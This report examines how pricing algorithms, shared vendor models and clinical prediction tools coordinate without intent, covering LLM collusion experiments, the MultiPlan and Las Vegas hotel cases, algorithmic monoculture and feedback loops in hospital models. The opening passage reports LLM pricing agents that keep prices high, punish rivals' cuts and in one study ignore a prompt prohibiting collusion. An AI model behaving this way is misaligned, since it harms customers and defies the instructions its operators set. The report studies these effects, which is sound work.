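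Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents punished competitors for cutting prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that in this statistical test, the agents tended to raise prices after a competitor raised its price and to lower them after a competitor lowered its price. This fits a pattern of reward and punishment, but an agent that simply copied its rival would behave the same way. The agents' written plans help separate these explanations. When the researchers planted reasoning about undercutting in an agent's plans, lower prices followed, which suggests that the plans have some influence on the price.

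In newer experiments, the effect depends on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that placed a high value on future profits kept prices high, and differences between the agents weakened the collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, and could make collusion easier, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. The main results also held for GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model.

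A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5-mini's prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of supply and below the normal competitive price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, so such instructions may not work reliably. They could also push an insurer's prices too low, since an insurer needs a margin above expected claims to survive a bad year.

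### German petrol stations

The closest evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2023). Pricing algorithms spread widely among these stations from about 2016 or 2017. Companies rarely disclose what software they use, so the researchers inferred from how each station's prices moved whether it had adopted an algorithm.

According to Frick's summary of the results, stations' average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. The 9% rise in average station margins that Deng and colleagues cite from an earlier version of the study is a different measure.

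Grondin and colleagues object that field studies of this kind cannot separate collusion from better pricing. A station might earn more because its new software forecasts demand more accurately. But better forecasts should also help a station whose rivals have no such software, and the lone adopters did not benefit. This contrast is the strongest reason to think that interaction between the programs raised margins.

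The timing is harder to interpret. Margins did not rise at first, then climbed over about two years, which looks like learning but is faster than the simulated programs learned. Two years of hourly price changes is about 17,500 periods, a third of what Frick's programs needed and a small fraction of what Q-learning needs. The stations' software may have started with more information than the simulated programs had, or managers may have done the learning by adjusting their software as they saw how rivals responded. Frick notes that human petrol sellers in an earlier study took a similar time to learn to coordinate.

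Programs can also keep prices high without learning. Schlechtinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Musolff of sellers on Amazon, whose repricing software avoided a race to the bottom by raising prices at regular intervals. This may also be unintended coordination, although a seller who sets such a rule may well hope that others will raise their prices too.

### What changes when the product is insurance

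Calvano and colleagues varied their market in several ways that resemble features of insurance.

| Simulated market | Profit gain | Related feature of insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% | None |
| Three sellers | 64% | Several insurers competing for a customer |
| Four sellers | 56% | Several insurers competing for a customer |
| Random changes in demand | 70 to 80% | Uncertain sales |
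| One seller with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% | Insurers with different claim costs |
| Identical products | Over 77% | Standard policies that customers compare on price |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Under 60% | Insurers joining and leaving a market |

No single change removed the collusion, but the researchers tested each one separately, and an insurance market would combine most of them. Market entry and exit weakened the collusion most, making punishments mild and a sizable share of price cuts profitable.

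**Unknown claim costs.** An insurer sets a premium before it knows what the customer will claim, whereas a petrol station knows what its fuel cost. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies at $500, and each customer has a 5% chance of making an $8,000 claim. The insurer expects a profit of $100,000, but chance will typically move the result by about $55,000 in either direction. A 2% rise in the premium adds at most $10,000, so one year's profit is very weak evidence of whether the rise was a good idea. An insurer could reduce this problem by training its program on the claims its actuaries expect instead of the claims it receives.

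Uncertain costs also make a rival's price cut hard to interpret. The rival may be undercutting, or it may have new data showing that a group of drivers is safer than it thought. A program that punished every cut would start needless price wars, but rivals could easily undercut a program that ignored ambiguous cuts. Calvano and colleagues warn that lasting cost changes affecting only one firm could make collusion difficult to sustain, but they did not test such changes.

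**Adverse selection.** In the simulated markets, every customer costs the same to serve. In insurance, people who expect to claim are the most eager to buy, and an insurer that underestimates a customer's risk is the most likely to win that customer. Suppose a driver's yearly claims average $400, but two insurers estimate them at $380 and $420. If each adds $50 to its estimate, the driver buys from the first insurer for $430, and that insurer earns $30 on average instead of the $50 it planned.

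This makes undercutting less attractive, so premiums might stay high with little or no punishment. It also makes the competitive profit harder to calculate, and therefore collusion harder to measure. In the earlier example, a profit of 18 meant a gain of 80% when the competitive profit was 10. If the competitive profit were really 16, the gain would be (18 − 16) ÷ (20 − 16), or 50%.

In many American states, insurers must file their rates for products such as car insurance with a regulator, and some states must approve the rates before they take effect. These rules would make it hard for a program to explore by trying random premiums. Approval also delays a rival's punishment of an insurer that undercuts it. The undercutter in the earlier example lost money because its rival replied after one period. If the reply took three periods, the undercutter would earn 24 three times and then 11, 13,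 15 and 17, for a total of 128. It would earn 126 by leaving its premium alone, so undercutting would now pay. However, where filings are public, they make coordination easier by helping insurers watch each other's rates.

Many policies last a year, so customers usually compare premiums once a year, although an insurer may change its quotes for new customers more often. Even at one change a week, the 50,000 periods that Frick's programs needed would take about 960 years. Training in a simulation would be faster, but Eschenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that collusion learned this way would probably break down against real competitors.

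Long periods do suit collusion in that a discount factor of 0.95 is reasonable for a year, since it corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. If a period were an hour, the same factor would make next week's profit worth almost nothing today.

Comparison websites strengthen competition by letting customers see many quotes at once. They also let insurers see and answer each other's quotes quickly, which makes it easier to punish a rival for cutting prices. But an insurer has many prices to watch. If it divides drivers into ten age groups, ten areas and ten types of car, it has 1,000 premiums, and a Q-learning program with 15 possible prices for each would need a table of almost 3.4 million cells even against a single rival.

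These features make it unlikely that insurers' programs could learn to collude by trial and error alone. Language models are a more realistic concern, because they need no long period of exploration and could work from actuaries' cost estimates and rivals' public filings. Experiments with language models have so far used simple products with known costs, so it is unclear whether the models would keep premiums high when a rival's price cut could have an innocent cause. Where a regulator reviews rates, the insurer would also have to support the model's recommendation with evidence about expected claims and expenses, which would be hard if the premium was high only because competitors' premiums were high.

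## Competitors that use the same vendor or the same model

Insurers' programs can coordinate without learning from each other's moves if they all come from one vendor. When several competitors use the same pricing tool, known as a common pricing algorithm, it can shift all their prices in the same direction as soon as they install it. A shared tool can also give every user the same wrong answer about the same person, whether or not it sets prices.

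### How MultiPlan prices a medical bill

The main example in health insurance is MultiPlan, now called Claritev. Its software recommends how much insurers and other payers should pay for out-of-network care, where the provider has no contract with the patient's insurer and so no price agreed in advance.

According to Judge Matthew Kennelly's opinion in *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation* (2025), payers used to handle these bills by looking up a benchmark that reflected what providers in the area publicly charged for the service, and they usually offered 80 to 90% of it. A provider could accept this as part payment and bill the patient for the rest, which is called balance billing.

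MultiPlan's program, Data iSight, bases its figure on the provider's costs and the median payment for similar services, which tends to produce a lower result. The payer can adjust the result, for example by setting a maximum. MultiPlan then offers to negotiate with the provider on the payer's behalf, and a provider that accepts its offer must give up balance billing. Providers allegedly accept the first offer more than 95% of the time.

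Suppose a surgeon bills $2,000 for an operation with a benchmark of $1,500. A payer that offered 80% of the benchmark would have paid $1,200, and the surgeon could have billed the patient for the other $800. If Data iSight recommends $700, the surgeon can accept it as full payment, or refuse it and try to collect from the patient and the insurer.

MultiPlan's fee depends on the savings compared with the original bill, according to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*. If the fee were 10% of the savings on a $2,000 bill, MultiPlan would earn $130 by recommending a payment of $700 and $80 by recommending $1,200. MultiPlan therefore has its own incentive to recommend low payments to every client.

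Cigna began using Data iSight in April 2015. UnitedHealth and some Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers allegedly had contracts by about 2016, and hundreds of payers did by 2018. The providers say MultiPlan eventually served more than 700 payers and processed over 80% of out-of-network payments in 2019.

Payers in this market shared a tool before MultiPlan. In 1998 UnitedHealth bought the two databases used for the old benchmarks and merged them into a subsidiary, Ingenix. Most payers relied on Ingenix for about a decade, and its figures were lower than providers expected, which left patients with larger bills. After an investigation by New York's attorney general, UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to close Ingenix and pay $50 million towards an independent replacement, FAIR Health. UnitedHealth, Aetna, Cigna and others had to use FAIR Health for at least five years and moved to MultiPlan as those obligations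 ended.

The providers cite Ingenix as evidence of past collusion. But the settlements could also explain the timing without collusion, because several large insurers became free to change tools at around the same time.

### Why coordinated buyers pay less

Insurers buy care from hospitals and doctors, so coordination between insurers lowers what they pay, whereas coordination between petrol stations, which sell fuel, raises prices.

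Suppose five insurers each cover a fifth of a clinic's patients and pay $1,000 for a treatment. If one insurer cuts its payment to $700, the clinic can turn away that insurer's patients and try to replace them. Patients may then switch insurers if clinics no longer accept their insurance. The industry calls this kind of loss "abrasion", and fear of it keeps payments up. If all five insurers cut their payments to $700, the clinic would have to turn away every patient to avoid the low rate, and patients would gain nothing by switching. The clinic will probably accept $700 if that covers its costs.

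The defendants argue that MultiPlan reduces costs for insurers and their members by lowering payments to providers. Kennelly replied that competitors cannot justify fixing a price by pointing out that it is low. The complaints describe providers that have closed or are close to closing, and two of these providers blame MultiPlan. Insurers could also keep the savings instead of lowering premiums.

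A complaint filed in July 2026 alleges that the effects reached insurers that never used MultiPlan (Romero, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, 2026). This is economically plausible because once most insurers pay the clinic $700, it has little reason to hold out for $1,000 from a sixth insurer that sets its payments by hand.

### Agreement or independent choice

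The providers say the payers agreed to fix prices through MultiPlan. MultiPlan denies any illegal conspiracy and says its rates are only recommendations. If the providers are right, this is an ordinary cartel that uses software. It is unintended coordination if each payer bought the tool for its own reasons and payments fell together anyway.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't require rivals to compete. When nobody has admitted to an agreement, courts look for parallel conduct together with "plus factors", circumstances that suggest the competitors had an understanding.

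Kennelly found parallel conduct in the payers' move from the old benchmarks to MultiPlan. He cited a similar 2023 decision about landlords who had stopped prioritising full buildings and begun using RealPage's rent-setting software. The payers objected that they had joined at different times, could customise the tool and could ignore its results. Kennelly answered that members of a conspiracy can join at different times. He also noted that MultiPlan's own papers described typical settings, such as a cap of 250% of the Medicare rate for inpatient claims. Aetna's contract barred it from reducing the rates that MultiPlan negotiated for it.

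One plus factor was that a payer acting alone would have risked losing customers by cutting its payments. The defendants pointed out that Cigna adopted the tool early, and that the providers offered little evidence that Cigna lost customers. Kennelly thought the losses would come late, because providers first have to notice the low payments. But this delay weakens the providers' argument, since an insurer that expected to save money for a year before losing any customers might have chosen MultiPlan without an agreement.

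The other main factor was the exchange of confidential information. Kennelly was not persuaded that Data iSight itself pools the payers' private data, because according to MultiPlan's papers it uses public sources. The allegations about MultiPlan's staff are stronger. In one email, an executive offered to bring UnitedHealth "back into alignment with its primary competitor group" on out-of-network costs.

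In June 2025, Kennelly allowed the antitrust claims to proceed. At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the payers conspired or that payments fell because of the software.

HFMA reported that by the summer of 2026, 36 test cases were moving towards trials projected for early 2028. The providers say their damages could exceed $100 billion before the tripling that antitrust law allows. Kennelly has also rejected a defence that the providers' improper billing should limit what they recover. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *5 health system vs. payer lawsuits to watch* that Arizona's attorney general filed a separate suit in June, and that a smaller case makes similar claims about another pricing vendor, Zelis.

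Other courts have reached different conclusions about similar claims. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against an anaesthesia practice whose payments from one large health plan had allegedly fallen by about 80%. According to *New York anesthesia practice loses antitrust suit against UnitedHealthcare, MultiPlan* (Becker's ASC), the court held that lower payments alone are not an antitrust injury and that insurers may bargain aggressively. The drop came after a different law began to govern the plan's bills, so it was weaker evidence of coordination than a fall in payments across hundreds of payers.

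In September a California appeals court revived another suit against MultiPlan. Varona reports in *Calif. Appeals Court Revives Antitrust Suit Against Claritev* (2026) that the court treated insurers' payments as prices, which makes fixing them an antitrust matter. Perlman reports in *Claritev Says It Wasn't Target Of Criminal Antitrust Probe* (2026) that, according to a June statement by Claritev, the Justice Department was ending a criminal grand jury investigation of the health insurance industry and was not targeting the company.

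### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over shared pricing software, because they could not show an agreement between the hotels. The software, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day and can take rivals' public prices into account. Its vendor, Cendyn, advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. The hotels had adopted GuestRev one by one between 2004 and about 2014.

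Bea held that competitors do not break the law merely by independently buying the same software and then charging more. He compared GuestRev to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

Bea wrote that an agreement between the hotels to follow GuestRev's recommendations would be illegal even if the recommendations were not binding, but the guests had given up that claim on appeal. He added that the analysis might change if the vendor shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, and he did not decide whether a hotel may hand over its pricing decisions entirely. Law360 reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 20 April 2026.

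| | Las Vegas hotels | MultiPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between competitors | The guests dropped this claim | Kennelly found the claim plausible |
| Confidential information | No claim that the vendor shared it | Claims that the vendor's staff passed it on |
| Freedom to depart from the tool | Staff with permission could override prices | Payers could adjust rates, but at least one contract barred cuts to negotiated rates |
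| Risk of acting alone | Not a basis for the decision | A payer that cut payments alone might lose customers |
| Result | Dismissed | Heading for trial |

The two rulings are compatible. Under both, competitors' use of the same tool is not enough on its own, and the rulings differ mainly because the providers alleged more than the guests did. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objects that Bea's reasoning exempts from scrutiny an increasingly common practice that experts agree can raise prices.

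Bea's comparison with market research fits a tool that reports on customers better than it fits one that reacts to rivals. Suppose two hotels use a program that sets each price at $50 plus 60% of the other hotel's price. Both prices settle at $125. If the vendor raises the 60% to 70% for both hotels, both prices settle at about $167. If only one hotel gets the update, its price settles at about $147 and the other's at about $138. Much of the increase therefore occurs because both hotels get the same update, although they have exchanged no private data and neither has chosen a price of $167. A court that followed *Gibson* would probably find nothing illegal in this, though some states have since passed laws aimed at common pricing algorithms.

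### The same mistake five times

A shared tool can do harm even where its users are not competing on price. Suppose five insurers each wrongly reject 10% of the people who should qualify for a policy. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

If all five competitors use the same model with the same information, a qualified applicant has a 10% chance of being rejected by all of them. Among a million qualified applicants, the number rejected by all five rises from 10 to 100,000.

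Each insurer makes as many mistakes as before, so none would notice a difference in its own records. If the mistakes were independent, about 410,000 of the million applicants would be wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all of them could get a policy from another insurer. Sharing the model concentrates the same 500,000 wrong rejections on 100,000 people.

This matters even when insurers share a model only partly. Suppose five insurers follow a common judgement in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest. The chance that all five wrongly reject the same person is then about 3%, which is 3,000 times what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

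Researchers call the widespread use of one model "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would.

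For example, two hospitals are each hiring a surgeon, and one applicant is outstanding. Each hospital's own staff identify this applicant half the time, independently of the other's. A model that both hospitals could buy identifies the applicant 70% of the time. The hospitals choose in random order, and a hospital that fails to identify the outstanding applicant hires someone else. The table shows a hospital's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

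| | Other hospital relies on its staff | Other hospital uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital relies on its staff** | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| **Hospital uses the model** | 52.5% | 35% |

Each hospital does better using the model, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring the applicant, compared with 37.5% if both had relied on their staff. This is because the second hospital now repeats the first one's mistake instead of having a fresh chance to spot someone the first missed. The situation has the same structure as the billing contest, except that the tool costs nothing and is more accurate than the people it replaces. The hospitals do best jointly when one uses the model and the other its staff, in which case the applicant gets a job 85% of the time.

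Rishi Bommasani and colleagues studied repeated rejection in 2022. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the example of the five insurers, that ratio is 10,000. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably produced more of these shared failures. Building different systems on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted the model.

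Monoculture can also help some applicants. Peng and Garg (2024) studied markets with a limited number of jobs, where employers that agree on the best candidates all make offers to the same people. Those people choose the job they like most and the other employers hire someone else, so about as many people find work as when employers disagree. This is less reassuring in insurance, because an insurer has no fixed number of policies to sell and need not reconsider a rejected applicant when another customer goes elsewhere.

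### How often language models err alike

Companies might try to avoid shared mistakes by buying from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 language models and the other from 71, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

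In the collection of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

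Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each company used a language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. When 20 companies each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 75% if the companies had all used one model, and 0.3% if they had ranked applicants at random. Using a variety of models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants with no interviews, but the companies' decisions were still far from independent.

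Some of this agreement reflects accurate ranking. If 20 companies ranked everyone perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the same 75%. Random ranking is therefore a poor baseline. Random guessing is too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of monoculture depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like and on which models and questions the researcher compares.

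*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes. The figures would be more informative if compared with the same measurement for people who had forecast separately. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

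*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) expresses the effect of correlation as a loss of independent opinions. A standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine agents evidently added little.

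Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers, it overrated the less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A health insurer that uses a second language model to review the first one's denials could have the same problem, even if it buys the two from different companies.

### Why insurers fear a shared failure

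Insurers also sell cover against other companies' mistakes, and this business depends on customers not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim because its AI tool has failed. The insurer expects claims of $100 million a year, and if the failures are independent, the actual total will typically differ from this by only about $10 million. The insurer can therefore charge each clinic slightly more than $10,000 a year and be fairly sure of paying every claim.

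If all the clinics use the same tool and it fails for all of them together, the expected cost is still $100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other year claims total $10 billion. An insurer charging the same premium would need about a century of premium income to pay them. Insuring more clinics makes total claims more predictable when the clinics' failures are independent, but when they all fail together it only increases the size of the loss.

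A correlation of just 0.01 between any two clinics' losses would raise the typical variation in the yearly total from $10 million to about $100 million. An insurer that covers clinics with different tools spreads its risk less than it seems if those tools rely on the same underlying model, and the clinics may not know whether they do. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate the 1%.

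Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Because the Verisk exclusions are optional, their publication does not show how many policies contain them.

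An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the clinic with the risk. A broad exclusion also removes cover for isolated mistakes that the insurer could easily afford, such as a single clinic setting up its AI scribe incorrectly. An insurer could instead cover AI failures up to a fixed total for all its customers that use the same vendor, but it would have to find out which tools they use. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies developed by the company Armilla that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

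### The case for sharing

A vendor that serves many insurers can learn from more cases than any one of them has, and it can spread development costs across them. Small insurers may have no realistic alternative. Kennelly rejected the providers' argument that buying MultiPlan's services made no sense when cheaper tools existed, because the complaints gave no reason to think that those tools were as good or that every payer could build its own. Bea warned that a ban on sharing a supplier with competitors could force a business to use an inferior one or go without.

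When insurers share a model, auditors also have only one model to check. A regulator who finds that it mistakes a common medicine for a sign of serious illness can have the vendor correct it for every insurer at once. With five separate models, the regulator would have to find and fix up to five different faults. However, a vendor's update can also introduce a new fault for every insurer at once.

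A shared model's better accuracy may not make up for its repeated mistakes when people apply to more than one insurer. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, while five separate models would each reject 10%. The shared model is better for someone who applies to only one insurer. But a person who applies to two has a 4% chance of being wrongly rejected by both under the shared model, compared with 1% if the separate models make errors independently. A shared model therefore does the least harm where people get only one decision, such as when a patient's only insurer reviews a claim.

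*Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Five insurers might therefore be able to use different models without making more mistakes in total. This may be difficult with language models, because Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate ones also tend to make the same mistakes.

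## Clinical algorithms that change each other's data and patients

Models bought from different developers are not independent if one model changes the patients or records that the others rely on. In a hospital, this influence can build over months, as each new model learns from records that earlier models helped to shape. It can also occur within minutes when two automatic devices treat the same patient.

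### How a prevented death misleads the next model

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find patients with low blood pressure and signs of infection. Without early treatment, 400 of every 1,000 such patients would die. The model flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, so it flags all of them. Staff treat them early and prevent half the deaths, so the hospital now records 200 deaths per 1,000.

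A year later, the hospital trains a new model on these records. Unless the records show which patients staff treated because of an alert, the new model learns that such patients have a 20% risk of death. It stops flagging them, and their death rate returns to 400 per 1,000. The next model learns the higher risk and flags them again, and the cycle repeats.

The alerts survive retraining only where staff ignore most of them. If staff act on 60% of alerts, 280 of every 1,000 patients die, which is still low enough that the next model doesn't flag such patients. If staff act on only 40%, 320 die and the next model keeps flagging them.

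If another vendor trains a model on the hospital's records, that model will also underestimate the risk, even if the vendor has never heard of the first model. Billing software can distort the records too, by adding diagnoses that doctors would not have written down.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes a default more likely. They write the retraining step as

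θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the settings of the current model, and D(θₜ) for the data that arise when people act on its predictions. Z is one record from those data, such as a patient's test results and outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The hospital uses the current model, collects the resulting records, and then picks the model that would have predicted them best. The data therefore depend on the model already in use, whereas ordinary machine learning treats them as fixed.

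A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. Suppose staff have no 30% threshold and instead treat patients more intensively the higher their predicted risk, so that the death rate is 40% minus half the predicted risk. If the first model predicts 40%, the next four predict 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and later predictions settle at about 26.7%. Each prediction is half as far from this value as the one before and on the opposite side of it, so the loop gain has a size of 0.5 and the swings die out.

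Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down in this way if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data and the error measure has certain mathematical properties. A treatment threshold breaks the first condition, because a patient may be treated if one model predicts 31% but not if an almost identical model predicts 29%.

A stable model can still lead to bad decisions. Its prediction of 26.7% is correct for patients who receive the treatment that it triggers, but a doctor who took it as the risk without treatment would greatly underestimate that risk, which is 40%. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is not true if the hospital adds or removes other models.

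In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In the hospital example, the more deaths the alerts prevent, the less evidence remains that the patients were in danger.

### The intensive care simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of these effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, published in October 2023. They used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One model predicted death and another predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers simulated the use of these models, varying how often clinicians followed them and how well the resulting treatment worked.

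The researchers set the models to a sensitivity of 90%, which for the mortality model means flagging 90% of the patients who die. They then measured specificity, the share of the other patients that a model correctly leaves unflagged. With sensitivity fixed, a worse model raises more false alarms.

| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains the mortality model once after using it | The model loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
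| The hospital uses the kidney model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients will die and specificity falls from 80% to 60%, the model still flags 90 of the 100 patients who will die, but it also flags 360 survivors instead of 180. The share of alerts that are correct falls from one in three to one in five.

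Retraining is the usual remedy for a hospital model that has become less accurate, but according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the newly trained models did worse than the original in every scenario. Keeping the original does not fully solve the problem either, because patients and treatments also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Vaid and colleagues conclude that no single method of updating seems to work everywhere.

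The scenario with a new mortality model is the clearest case of unintended coordination. Nobody designed the kidney model to affect predictions of death, but by preventing kidney injuries, it changed which patients died and therefore what the mortality model learned.

The loss of accuracy when both models run together is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect lives saved. If the kidney alert leads staff to save a patient whom the mortality model expected to die, the mortality model's warning counts as a false alarm even though it was sound.

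The results vary widely because the study used a range of assumptions about clinicians and treatments. Vaid and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much good it will do. The study covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. Vaid, who told Medical Xpress (2023) that "we live in a model-eat-model world", still thinks the problem extends well beyond hospitals.

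### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can also stay accurate because decisions based on it harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

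To see the effect on accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone is treated | Six-month survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model looks more accurate. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example it rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap between the groups.

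Retraining would not reveal the mistake. A new model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would keep refusing them radiotherapy. This harmful model is performatively stable, whereas the life-saving alert with its 30% threshold is not. Another vendor's model trained on the same records would appear to confirm the first one independently.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in the AUC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

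| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The infection alert fits the top row, so its falling accuracy suggests that it is working. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw that alert and keep the radiotherapy policy.

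A similar problem affects calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed outcomes and was no use for treatment decisions.

These results are mathematical and do not show how often hospitals make this mistake. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. Doctors sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use risk scores to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. Whether this does harm depends on whether the treatment would have worked.

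### Two automatic controllers and one patient

Closed-loop controllers measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment without waiting for staff. The main argument for them is speed. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when blood pressure drops too low.

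Two controllers may treat a patient who has lost blood and needs sedation. One gives fluid to raise the blood pressure. The other gives the sedative propofol, guided by the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 on which a lower number means deeper sedation. Fluid dilutes the propofol in the blood and lightens the sedation, so the second controller gives more propofol. Propofol relaxes the blood vessels and lowers the pressure, so the first controller gives more fluid. Yin, Tivay and colleagues call this a "vicious circle" in *Conflicting Interactions in Multiple Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Treatments*.

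A small example with invented numbers shows how two stable controllers can form an unstable pair. Suppose 10 mg of propofol lowers the BIS by 2 points and the blood pressure by 2 mmHg (the usual unit of blood pressure), while 100 ml of fluid raises the pressure by 2 mmHg and the BIS by 3 points. A noise then raises the patient's BIS by 2 points. A sedation controller working alone gives 10 mg and stops. A fluid controller working alone would correct a fall of 2 mmHg with 100 ml and stop. Together they continue:

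| Round | Propofol added | Fluid added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mg | 100 ml |
| 2 | 15 mg | 150 ml |
| 3 | 23 mg | 225 ml |
| 4 | 34 mg | 338 ml |
| 5 | 51 mg | 506 ml |

The loop gain is 1.5, because 10 mg of propofol leads to 100 ml of fluid, which leads to another 15 mg of propofol. If 100 ml of fluid raised the BIS by only 1 point, the gain would be 0.5, and the doses would shrink each round, adding up to 20 mg of propofol and 200 ml of fluid. At a gain of 1.5, no combination of extra fluid and extra propofol can bring both readings back to target. Faster or more precise controllers would not help, so someone has to relax one of the targets.

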